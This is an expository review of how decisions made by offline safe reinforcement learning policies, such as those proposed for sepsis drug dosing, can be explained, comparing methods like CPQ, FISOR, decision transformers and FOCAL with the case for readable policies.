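# Explaining the decisions of safe reinforcement learning systems trained on recorded data

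## Learning a safe policy from records, and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical score of the outcomes. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past records, without new trials. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score that measures harm and a limit on how much harm to accept. Researchers combine the two for work where experiments are dangerous but records exist, such as intensive care and driving. The resulting rule is usually a neural network, and the people who have to act on its output generally cannot see the reasons for it.

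### Dosing in sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Intensive care doctors treat the resulting fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the right balance between the two is still debated.

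In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) set out to learn that balance from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. Their system, the AI Clinician, has the standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The *state* describes a patient at one moment, using 48 recorded variables such as vital signs, laboratory values and demographics, which the system condenses into one of 750 groups of similar patients. An *action* is a pair of doses for a four-hour period, one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The *reward* comes only at the end and is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards, here at most 18 decisions over 72 hours. A *policy* is a rule that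 maps each state to an action, and the *behaviour policy* is how the Boston doctors chose doses in the recorded cases.

The AI Clinician learned offline, but it has no separate measure of harm, so a policy is penalized when a patient dies but not for a reckless dose that the patient survives. Habli and colleagues point out that the system also ignores the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

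A *cost* fills that gap by putting a number on the harm at each step. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, tried about the simplest one possible for sepsis: 1 whenever fluid exceeds 2,000 mL in four hours, plus 1 whenever vasopressor exceeds 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per minute. With a cost and a limit on it, the dosing problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formal problem of the field. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

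$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \text{ while keeping } \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa$$

where π is the policy, τ a trajectory, R(τ) and C(τ) the total reward and total cost along that trajectory, and κ the cost limit. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the trajectories that would occur if π made the decisions. In words: find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the limit.

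A policy can respect a limit on average cost while far exceeding it for some patients, which matters when explaining the policy. Suppose the limit is 1, nine patients in ten incur no cost, and the tenth incurs a cost of 10. The average is exactly 1, so "the policy respects its cost limit" is true, but it gives the tenth patient's doctor no assurance. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways of writing the constraint, including a stricter one that requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. They count the limit on average total cost among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward.

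Some methods work instead with *feasible states*. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines a state as feasible if some policy, starting there, can satisfy the constraint at every later step. From an infeasible state, every policy eventually violates the constraint. A patient may well arrive in intensive care in an infeasible state, and an explanation that then attributes the violation to the recommended dose is wrong, because no policy could have prevented it.

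Someone also has to choose the cost, and groups working on the same disease have chosen different ones. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, set limits on the patient's condition rather than on the drug. Oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92% and urine output at or above 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses blood lactate, with a threshold of 8.5 mmol/L.

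The choice of cost can lead a policy to give far too much of a drug or far too little. Fang and colleagues examined an earlier sepsis policy that had no cost limit. It recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms in 7.44% of cases, against 2.27% for physicians, and changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms from one time point to the next in 21.00% of cases, against 2.45%. They then trained a policy under their simple cost, and its highest vasopressor dose was 0.0011 micrograms, about a hundredth of a typical dose and too little to treat anyone. They fault the cost for being the same at 2,001 mL of fluid as at 3,000 mL, and for ignoring what a particular patient could tolerate. A doctor who asked why this policy gave almost no vasopressor would learn little from the patient's chart, because the reason is how the designers wrote the cost.

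### Why the learning is offline, and what follows

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which cannot be done on sepsis patients. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) rule out using a partially trained policy on a patient and suggest that learning from treatment histories may be the only option. Offline training itself harms nobody, since the program takes no actions while it learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the danger of offline learning to the program's inability to check its extrapolations, and the danger of online learning to exploration.

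A policy learned from records has to extrapolate. To do better than the doctors, it must at some point do something they did not, and the records contain only the outcomes of what they did. Any claim of improvement therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened if the doctors had acted differently.

The trouble is worst for *out-of-distribution actions*, those that the records contain rarely or never in the state at hand. Sepsis records have many such gaps. In the data behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, so there is little evidence about high doses for most kinds of patient. Suppose that in one state 190 patients received a low dose and 80% of them survived, while two received a high dose and both lived. A naive learner would estimate 100% survival for the high dose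 and recommend it. An offline learner can't correct this estimate as an online learner soon would, because it can't try the high dose on more patients. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

The same error is harder to spot with neural networks. Most methods train a *critic*, a function that predicts the future reward or future cost of taking an action in a state. A critic produces a prediction for any dose, even one that doesn't appear in the records, and some of these predictions are too high or too low. Because the policy selects the action with the best prediction, it tends to choose actions whose reward is overestimated or, worse, actions whose harm is underestimated.

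Mistakes also compound, because one odd dose puts the patient in a condition the records do not cover, where the learner is more likely to err again. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a favourable case, in which the records give the correct action in every state and the learner only has to imitate. If it errs with probability ε on states like those in the records, the best available upper bound on its expected number of mistakes over H decisions grows with H²ε. If it could collect new data by following its own policy and have the correct actions filled in, the bound would grow only with Hε. Over 18 dosing decisions, the two differ by a factor of 18.

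Yan and colleagues trained a policy offline on 18,923 sepsis stays, using a learned model of how patients respond and enforcing the limits on oxygen saturation and urine output. The policy scored close to zero on their measure of agreement with clinicians' decisions. When they added a component that kept both states and actions near the recorded ones, the same method scored 0.549. Even without that component, the safety limits reduced the number of unsafe patient states, but they did not keep the policy near the recorded data, where the model's predictions are reliable. An offline safe method therefore has to seek high reward, stay within the safety limits, and stay close to the data, and any of these aims may have determined a particular dose.

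### What counts as an explanation

People use "interpretable" to mean several different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers routinely called models interpretable without saying which meaning they intended. He was writing about models that predict, but his main distinction also applies to models that act. A person may understand a model because they can see how it works, or may be given an explanation of its output that a separate procedure produced afterwards.

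An *interpretable policy* is one that a person can read and follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or an equation. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training, and the policy itself stays opaque. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning in general. It lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and another 34 that train a readable stand-in to imitate an opaque policy. A stand-in, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network, becomes the policy if the hospital uses it to dose patients. If the hospital doses by the network and shows doctors the tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and its usefulness depends on its *fidelity*, meaning how closely it matches what the network does.

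A tree can have high fidelity and still misdescribe the policy at least once for most patients. If it agrees with the network on 95% of decisions and the disagreements are independent, a patient with 18 decisions has only about a 40% chance of having no disagreements. The tree and the network may also rely on different facts about the patient even when they agree on the dose. A fluent explanation can also have little fidelity. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second learned to produce comments like those of human players. The comments could sound right even if they didn't describe the first model's decisions.

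A model's *simulatability* is how easily a person can work out by hand what it does. Lipton observes that this may mean either following the computation for one decision or taking in the model as a whole. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but choosing a dose for one patient uses only ten of them, so a nurse could check that dose in a minute. Nobody could hold the entire tree in mind and say whether it has a dangerous branch.

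The AI Clinician's policy is hard to follow by hand, even though it is only a table of 750 rows with a pair of doses in each. Finding a patient's row means comparing 48 values with the centre of each of 750 groups, which takes 36,000 comparisons, and the row has no clinical description. Komorowski and colleagues describe the system's decisions as clinically interpretable, but they base this on a post-hoc analysis in which they fitted a separate model to see which variables best predicted the doses and found those variables medically sensible.

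(More recent work also applies the word to explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) takes it to mean how far an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. A good score on that test does not make the model itself any easier to follow.)

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Some explain a single decision, such as "The dose went up because this patient's blood pressure fell", and may not hold for another patient. Others describe the whole policy, such as "The policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors do". That description is true of the AI Clinician, which would have had patients in its test hospitals on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, but it doesn't explain any single dose. Between these two, Saulières adds explanations of a particular sequence of actions, which suit treatments that make sense only over several steps.

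An explanation also differs from a *justification*, which gives reasons to think a recommendation is right rather than describing how it came about. Either can exist without the other. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The explanation was accurate, since asthmatics in the records did die less often. But they died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have been disastrous. The faithful explanation was valuable because it exposed the lack of a justification. Yan and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy close to recorded practice makes it more interpretable, but this seems to confuse explanation with justification. Closeness to practice is some reason to trust a dose, but it does not show how the policy arrived at it.

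### Who is asking

A clinician wants to know whether to give this dose to this patient now. Habli and colleagues point out that some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so a system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. An explanation of the single decision helps if it is short enough to read in time and shows which inputs drove the dose, because the clinician can then notice a missing or mistaken one.

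Developers want to know where the policy is likely to fail, so they need a view of the whole policy, including the states where it relies on little data and any odd behavior caused by a badly written cost function. They can also spend weeks studying it, which a clinician cannot.

A regulator has to decide whether the system is acceptably safe for a defined use in future patients. To support that decision, developers usually write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument with supporting evidence. A safety case might justify the system without explaining any individual dose.

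The patient or family asks why the doctor followed the recommendation and who answers for the result. These are questions of *accountability*, the ability to show the basis of a decision and to identify who must answer for it. Lipton argues that an explanation useful for contesting a decision must rest on falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false. Habli and colleagues, who set legal liability aside, take from philosophy two conditions for holding a person morally accountable, namely control over the decision and sufficient understanding of it. A doctor who accepts a dose recommended by the AI Clinician has the final say, but did not control how the system reached its recommendation and may not understand it. An explanation can help with understanding, but it is much less clear that it restores control.

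Researchers have responded to these demands in four ways. Some replace the network with a policy simple enough for a person to read. Others keep the complex policy and explain its behaviour after training. A third group, more modestly, explains only the safety rules, which determine what the policy may not do, and leaves the rest unexplained. A fourth traces each decision back to the recorded cases that shaped it, so that a doctor can see which past patients influenced a recommended dose.

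## How each added component makes a decision harder to explain

Designers build an offline safe policy from several parts, each of which can change the action the policy chooses. A truthful explanation of that choice has to name the parts that affected it, so explanations get longer as designers add parts. All the methods below learn from recorded data and use some measure of harm, and none of them yields an interpretable policy. Their developers tested them on simulated robots and cars, so the sepsis examples below are hypothetical.

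### Copying the records, then improving on them

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. If a hospital used such a network to choose doses, it could explain a decision briefly by saying that doctors usually gave this dose to patients like this one. The only obscure part of that explanation is "like this one", because nobody chose the network's measure of similarity and it is hard to interpret.

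Copying the doctors' decisions also reproduces their mistakes. A designer can remove every trajectory that broke the cost limit before training, but then anyone explaining a decision must also say which patients were left out. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this filtering often discards high-reward decisions too. For example, a patient's first day of treatment may have been excellent even if a violation occurred on the third.

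To do better than the records, a method needs a reward critic. Its training rule is

$$Q_r(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r(s',a')]$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, a′ the action that the policy would take there, and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The critic therefore learns largely from its own prediction for the next state. Its figure for a dose given now also assumes that the policy will choose every later dose. If the doctor follows the system once and then goes back to ordinary practice, the figure no longer describes that patient. The truthful answer becomes "this dose has the highest predicted benefit, provided that the policy also chooses the later doses".

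Errors in a reward critic matter only if they change the ranking of the actions. If a critic overrates every dose by five points, the same dose still ranks highest. A cost critic is trained by the same rule, with costs in place of rewards, but the method compares its predictions with a fixed limit, so an error can matter even if it leaves the ranking unchanged. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a small underestimate of cost can make a policy unsafe, and a small overestimate can make it needlessly cautious.

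### The exchange rate between benefit and harm

The usual way to combine the two critics is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which is the learned exchange rate between reward and cost. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - \kappa)$$

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the predicted average cost is above the limit κ, λ rises. If the average is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. In any one state this pushes the policy toward the action with the highest value of predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost.

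Suppose action A has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 3, and action B has 8 and 1.

| Multiplier | Pessimism penalty on B | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | A |
| 1.5 | none | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 | B |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 | A |

The predictions for A and B don't change from row to row. A wins with the low multiplier because of its greater benefit, and B wins with the high one because it does less harm. In the last row, the records contain few cases of B, so the method deducts 2 points from B's score and A wins again. Telling a doctor that A "has the greater predicted benefit" would be true in both the first row and the last, but it would not be enough to explain the choice in the last row, where B would have won without the penalty.

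The multiplier also makes one patient's treatment depend on other patients, because it depends on the average cost over all states. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 2 and half of the patients face the choice between A and B. The other half have only one possible treatment, with a cost of 1. If everyone in the first group gets A, the average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which meets the limit, so the multiplier can stay at 0.5. Now suppose the second group is sicker and its only treatment has a cost of 3. Giving A to the first group would bring the average to 3, so the multiplier rises past 1 and the first group gets B. Their treatment changes even though their condition and the predictions for A and B are the same, so a truthful explanation to one of them would have to mention the second group.

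The best policy can also involve random choice. If the second group's treatment has a cost of 2, the limit allows exactly half of the first group to receive A. The multiplier is then 1, so A and B tie at 7 and the policy picks between them at random.

After training, the hospital receives a network that maps states to doses, and the multiplier λ isn't one of its inputs or outputs. The developers may have logged λ's final value, but λ changed throughout training, and its earlier values also shaped the network. The developers also can't determine what the policy would have done under a stricter limit without training again, because the method fixes the limit in advance.

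### When a high cost means "unrecorded"

An offline method must also keep the policy near the recorded data. The obvious way is to keep the multiplier and add a second constraint on how far the policy may depart from recorded behaviour. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the two constraints can conflict. If the records contain unsafe actions, a policy that matches the records will take some of them and may break the cost limit.

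Their own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the second constraint and treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. An auxiliary network first learns which actions are typical of the records in each state. During training, CPQ uses this network to flag any action the policy proposes that is too unusual. An extra term in the cost critic's training then raises the predicted cost of flagged actions until it passes a target, which Xu and colleagues set at 1.5 times the cost limit. When CPQ trains the policy, it counts the reward from any action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit as zero.

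With a limit of 10, an unrecorded dose gets a predicted cost of about 15. A well-documented dose that harmed many patients may get the same figure, so the predicted cost alone is not enough to distinguish a dose known to be harmful from one that is missing from the data. Xu and colleagues call this cost critic "distorted" and note that the inflated values spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data. The critic did not work well when they combined it with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

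The reward critic's estimates have the same ambiguity, because CPQ also applies its zero to the future reward they include. Suppose a dose earns 2 points now and leads to a state where the policy's next action is worth 8. With γ = 0.99, the dose is worth 2 + 0.99 × 8 = 9.92. If CPQ rates that next action as unsafe or unfamiliar, the dose is worth only 2. A low predicted benefit may therefore mean a poor outcome, a dangerous next step or a gap in the records.

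A score of zero works as a penalty only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. Under the AI Clinician's scoring, where a death earns −100, a score of zero would make a forbidden dose look better than a permitted one that will probably end in death. Designers would first have to shift the whole scale so that no reward was negative, and anyone reading the critic's scores would need to know about the shift.

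A system can be pessimistic and still show why it gave an action a high cost. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train several cost critics on the same data and score an action by their average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The critics tend to disagree more where data are scarce. Suppose there are four critics and the multiple is 2. If they all predict a cost of 3, the action scores 3. If they predict 0, 0, 2 and 2, the average and the standard deviation are both 1, so the action also scores 3. The critics agree that the first action is harmful but are uncertain about the second, and a doctor can see this difference if the system stores the average and the standard deviation separately. The separation is only partial in Guo and colleagues' method, because they also inflate each critic's predictions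 for the policy's own actions during training.

Pessimism can sometimes make a policy behave safely even without a cost limit. An explanation that attributes the safe behavior to the limit is then false, so it is especially important to report the effects of pessimism and the cost limit separately.

### Feasible and infeasible states

Feasibility-based methods do without the exchange rate. They replace the cost critic, which adds up future harm, with a hazard critic, which predicts the worst moment ahead. In a common version, each state with no cost has a violation score of −1 and each state with a cost has a score of 25. The value of a state is

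$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

where h(s_t) is the violation score at step t. In words: take the worst score that will occur from here on, under the policy that makes it as low as possible. A value of zero or below marks the state as feasible, and a positive value marks it as infeasible. In feasible states the policy pursues reward among safe actions. In infeasible states it ignores reward and tries to reduce the violation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) introduced an offline method of this type, called FISOR, which trains the hazard critic, the reward critic and the policy separately.

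This makes the explanation simpler in one way, because no multiplier links a patient's dose to the costs of other patients. But there are now two possible explanations. Either the dose has the highest predicted benefit among those that avoid a violation, or a violation seems unavoidable and this dose keeps it smallest. A small change in one laboratory value can move a patient from the first case to the second, where benefit is no longer part of the explanation.

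The boundary also contains a hidden judgement about risk. Suppose a dose leads to a violation at the next step with probability p, scored 25, and to lasting safety otherwise, scored −1. The hazard critic learns roughly the average, 25p − (1 − p), or 26p − 1. This is positive, and the dose is labelled "infeasible", whenever p is above about 4%. If the designers had scored a violation as 1 instead of 25, the threshold would be 50%. So where outcomes involve chance, "infeasible" means only that the risk has passed a level implied by the designers' choice of score.

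A hazard critic also needs examples of harm, and carefully collected records may contain few. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, study records with at most 100 unsafe transitions, or none. Their example is a robot whose operators stop it just before each collision. Every recorded state is safe, though the last one before each stop would have led to a crash. Their method, PROCO, has a large language model write the cost function from a description of the constraint, with instructions to make it stricter than the description. PROCO accepts the function if it catches every known violation and labels a reasonable share of the safe records as unsafe. A second model, trained on the records to predict how states change, then simulates what might happen next, and PROCO adds the simulated violations to the hazard critic's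 training data.

Xue and colleagues report far fewer violations on simulated robot tasks when they add PROCO to existing methods. But if a system that recommends doses used PROCO, the explanation for not choosing a higher dose may be that a language model wrote a rule and a simulator predicted that the dose would break it. This can happen even if no patient in the records suffered the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

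### Asking for an outcome

Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action from a recent stretch of states and actions. It has no critics or multiplier. Its other two inputs are a reward and a cost. During training, these are the totals that the recorded trajectory went on to accumulate, and in use, an operator enters the totals they want.

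*CORMA* (2026), a later method that builds on CDT, describes how these numbers change during use. After each action, the system subtracts the reward just received from the remaining reward target, and the cost just incurred from the remaining cost allowance. If the allowance starts at 3 and the first dose incurs a cost of 1, the network receives an allowance of 2 when it picks the second dose.

A truthful explanation now describes what people did in recorded cases that had a similar recent history and went on to earn the requested reward and incur the requested cost. The operator's request is therefore one of the reasons for the decision. This is useful in practice because a doctor can lower the requested cost from 3 to 1 and see at once whether the dose changes. With a Lagrangian method, answering that question would take a new round of training.

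The action also depends on how much of the allowance earlier doses have used up. Two patients in the same condition can receive different doses because one of them incurred more cost yesterday. The operator can also request an outcome that no recorded case achieved, such as a very high reward at no cost. Liu and colleagues found that simply adding a cost target to an ordinary decision transformer hardly ensures safety in practice. They therefore create extra training examples that pair impossible requests with the actions of the best safe trajectory in the records. In those examples, the requested reward and cost no longer describe what happened next.

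Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward and cost should be treated differently, because a reward target is something to aim for while a cost limit is something to stay under. They delete the trajectories that exceed the limit and relabel the rest as if each started with the full allowance. If the limit is 10 and a trajectory incurred a total cost of 4, they add 6 to its remaining cost at every step, so the label falls from 10 to 6 instead of from 4 to 0. The method met the limit on 35 of 38 simulated tasks. An operator who enters 10 is now asking for recorded behaviour with a total cost of anything up to 10, which is a sensible request but differs from what the same number means in CDT.

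Hu and colleagues reintroduce the critics. Their system gives the transformer several pairs of targets at once and gets a candidate action for each. It discards the actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining allowance, then takes the one with the highest predicted reward. The critics also guide the transformer during training. On a simulated hopping robot, the plain sequence model scored 0.04 for reward and exceeded the cost limit by 49%, while the full system scored 0.88 and used 45% of the limit. However, an explanation of the full system's decisions has to cover the recorded cases, the targets and both critics.

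### FOCAL, a system with most of the parts

Doctors often disagree, and a policy that averages their decisions can recommend a dose that none of them would choose. If half gave no vasopressor and half gave 0.4 micrograms, the average is 0.2. A *generative policy* avoids this by drawing an action at random from the actions that the records support. Diffusion policies such as FISOR's start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. A conditional variational autoencoder uses one network to turn the state and a random code into an action in a single step. With either method, an accurate explanation of the dose must include the random draw, because the same patient can get a different dose on a second run.

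Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the safety constraint into the random code itself. They train the autoencoder mainly on actions with a low safety cost, then restrict a second network's search for high reward to codes near the centre of the range. They call this form of the constraint more "tractable". It is easier for an optimizer to handle, but a doctor cannot check a limit on abstract coordinates.

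FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning), from November 2026, builds on that work and on FISOR. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes it in full. FOCAL starts with two reward critics and two hazard critics. For each action, it uses the lower reward prediction and the higher hazard prediction, so both estimates tend to be pessimistic. Another network estimates the hazard of the state itself.

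The system then trains its *actor*, the autoencoder that proposes actions. A rule decides which critic guides the actor on each recorded example:

| Estimated hazard of the state | Estimated hazard of the recorded action | What guides the actor |
|---|---|---|
| feasible | feasible | reward critics |
| infeasible | infeasible | hazard critics |
| feasible | infeasible | nothing; FOCAL skips the example |
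| infeasible | feasible | nothing; the estimates contradict each other |

In the first two cases, the actor learns to reproduce the recorded action with a correction. For a feasible example the target is

$$\hat a^* = a + \tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla Q_r(s,\hat a^*)$$

where a is the recorded action, ∇Q_r is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest, and λ_r sets the size of the step. For an infeasible example the correction points toward lower predicted hazard. This part is fairly easy to put into words: "what the doctor did, shifted somewhat toward greater predicted benefit".

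Two details make the decision harder to explain. FOCAL rescales the step for each batch of 1,024 examples by the average size of the critic's predictions, so the strength of the correction depends on which other records are in the batch. And although each example follows only one kind of critic, all the examples train the same network, so what the actor proposes for a stable patient may still reflect what it learned from patients beyond rescue.

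The skipped examples in the third row of the table are among the most instructive in the records because they show unsafe actions taken when harm was still avoidable. The critics learn from them but the actor does not, so the actor can still propose a similar action, which only a later check can block.

FISOR and several other methods use weighted copying instead of corrections. They imitate each recorded action with a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage over the alternatives. If the critic overrates an action by twice the method's temperature setting, the weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times too large, and a few records can dominate the result. FOCAL's correction is less sensitive to such errors, but it is also less closely tied to the records, because its target can be an action that nobody took, whereas weighted copying imitates only recorded actions.

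When FOCAL is in use, it first sets how widely to sample actions based on the estimated hazard of the current state. The spread is 1 for a hazard of −1 or lower, 0.6 for a hazard of −0.6, and 0.1 near or beyond the boundary, which keeps the candidate actions close to the most typical ones. FOCAL then draws 16 candidates, discards those with a positive predicted hazard, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted hazard.

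If a doctor asked why such a system had picked a certain dose, a complete answer might have several parts. The estimated hazard of the patient's state was −0.6, so the system drew 16 doses with a spread of 0.6. Of these, 11 passed the hazard critics' check, and the system picked the one with the highest predicted reward, using the lower of two estimates for each dose. The actor generates doses in this range because doctors gave similar doses to similar patients, with a shift toward greater predicted benefit. There may be a better dose that was not among the 16.

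A full explanation needs every part of that answer. On the simulated hopping robot, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered the cost from 40% of the limit to zero, so an account of the actor alone would miss much of what made the behaviour good. On a task in which a car drives to a goal, the cost exceeded the limit by 36% to 63% with every fixed spread that the developers tried, but was 80% of the limit with the adjustable spread.

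FOCAL's developers tested it on 26 of the 38 tasks in DSRL, the standard benchmark for offline safe learning, with three training runs per task. FOCAL's average cost stayed within the limit on all 26. The table gives averages for the three groups of tasks. A reward of 0 matches the worst trajectory in the records, and a reward of 1 matches the best. Cost is shown as a fraction of the limit.

| Group of tasks | FOCAL reward | FOCAL cost | FISOR reward | FISOR cost |
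|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 robot tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 robot tasks) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FOCAL clearly earned more than FISOR on the robot tasks. On the driving tasks, FOCAL earned about the same and came much closer to the limit. The 12 tasks left out of FOCAL's tests also include all five on which Hu and colleagues found that FISOR exceeded the limit, so the tested set may be easy for feasibility-based methods.

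"Within the limit" also refers to averages over runs. On one car-navigation task, FOCAL's three runs had a mean cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so at least one of the three trained policies must have exceeded the limit.

The hazard critics are also often wrong. FOCAL's developers compared the critics' ratings with what happened later in each episode. On the three tasks where violations occurred in this check, the critics had rated the action as feasible at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded or included a violation. Later actions may have caused some of those violations, so some of the ratings may have been correct. Still, an explanation such as "the system rated this dose as safe" can accurately describe how FOCAL chose a dose even when the dose is unsafe for the patient.

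### Simple policies from complicated training

FOCAL trains twelve networks, counting the slowly updated copies that stabilize its critics, and needs six of them whenever it picks an action. Other methods use almost none of their trained components after training ends. Guo and colleagues use a diffusion model to learn how the recorded policy behaved, and reward critics and a group of cost critics to improve on it. From these they extract the only network used after training, an ordinary one that gives a mean action for each state, with some random variation around it.

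Training also has no fixed trade-off between reward and cost to report, because the balance can change from one step to the next. At each step, the method compares the estimated average cost with the limit. If the cost is well below the limit, the policy moves in the direction that raises reward. If it is well above, the policy moves in the direction that lowers cost. If it is near the limit, the method averages the two directions, first removing from each any part that opposes the other.

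The extracted policy performed well on the four simulated running tasks that Guo and colleagues report in detail, staying within the cost limit on all of them and scoring between 0.68 and 0.88 for reward. But the extraction loses some information. The simple policy can centre on only one action per state, so where half the doctors give no vasopressor and half give 0.4 micrograms, it tends to settle on one of the two. Explaining that choice as what doctors do would then be accurate for only half of them.

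An explanation of an action can cover how the policy computes it from the patient's data, or why training produced a policy that computes it this way. The first requires examining only the single network. Simplifying the deployed policy shortens only this first explanation, because the second still involves the diffusion model, the critics, the cost limit and the records.

Extracting a policy can also remove reasons that a doctor might have wanted. FOCAL uses its critics in every choice, so the predicted hazard of a rejected dose is one of the actual reasons for rejecting it. The extracted policy does not use the critics after training. Developers could still run them alongside it and show their predictions, but those would be a post-hoc explanation, and the network might have picked the same dose even where the critics' predictions counted against it.

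Engineers who simplify policies in this way mostly want speed. On one walking task, FISOR needed about 18 seconds for 1,000 steps and FOCAL needed 1.43. The difference matters for a robot but hardly matters for a dose that a doctor reviews every four hours. A fast network is also not necessarily readable. A network that takes the AI Clinician's 48 variables as inputs, outputs two doses and has two hidden layers of the size FOCAL uses would have about 79,000 adjustable numbers. A readable policy would have to be far smaller. Even if it had only six rules, one rule might still use 65 rather than 60 because of a critic's error or another patient's cost.

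## The view that the policy itself should be simple enough to read

An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and its readers usually can't tell which. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use a model they can read rather than add an explanation to an unreadable one.

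Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores. That model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the simple model could predict the scores well and still be a false explanation of them.

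COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms have at least one, and a judge can't tell from the score. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate, and a judge can see at a glance what it leaves out. Similarly, if a patient has lost fluid that nobody recorded, a doctor with a readable policy could check whether fluid loss affects the dose at all.

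Rudin rejects as a myth the assumption, common among researchers, that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data that they could then correct. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task may need a black box, but she had not yet come across such a task.

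This evidence is about prediction, where the data eventually contain the right answer. A sepsis patient's records don't show which dose was right, and each dose changes the patient's later condition, so the evidence doesn't show that a readable policy can dose as well as an opaque one.

The worry about opacity applies here too. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier sepsis policy that gave severely ill patients less vasopressor than clinicians did. Because the policy was a neural network, it was hard to tell whether the lower doses reflected a real discovery or a quirk of the data. They consider this uncertainty unacceptable in clinical practice.

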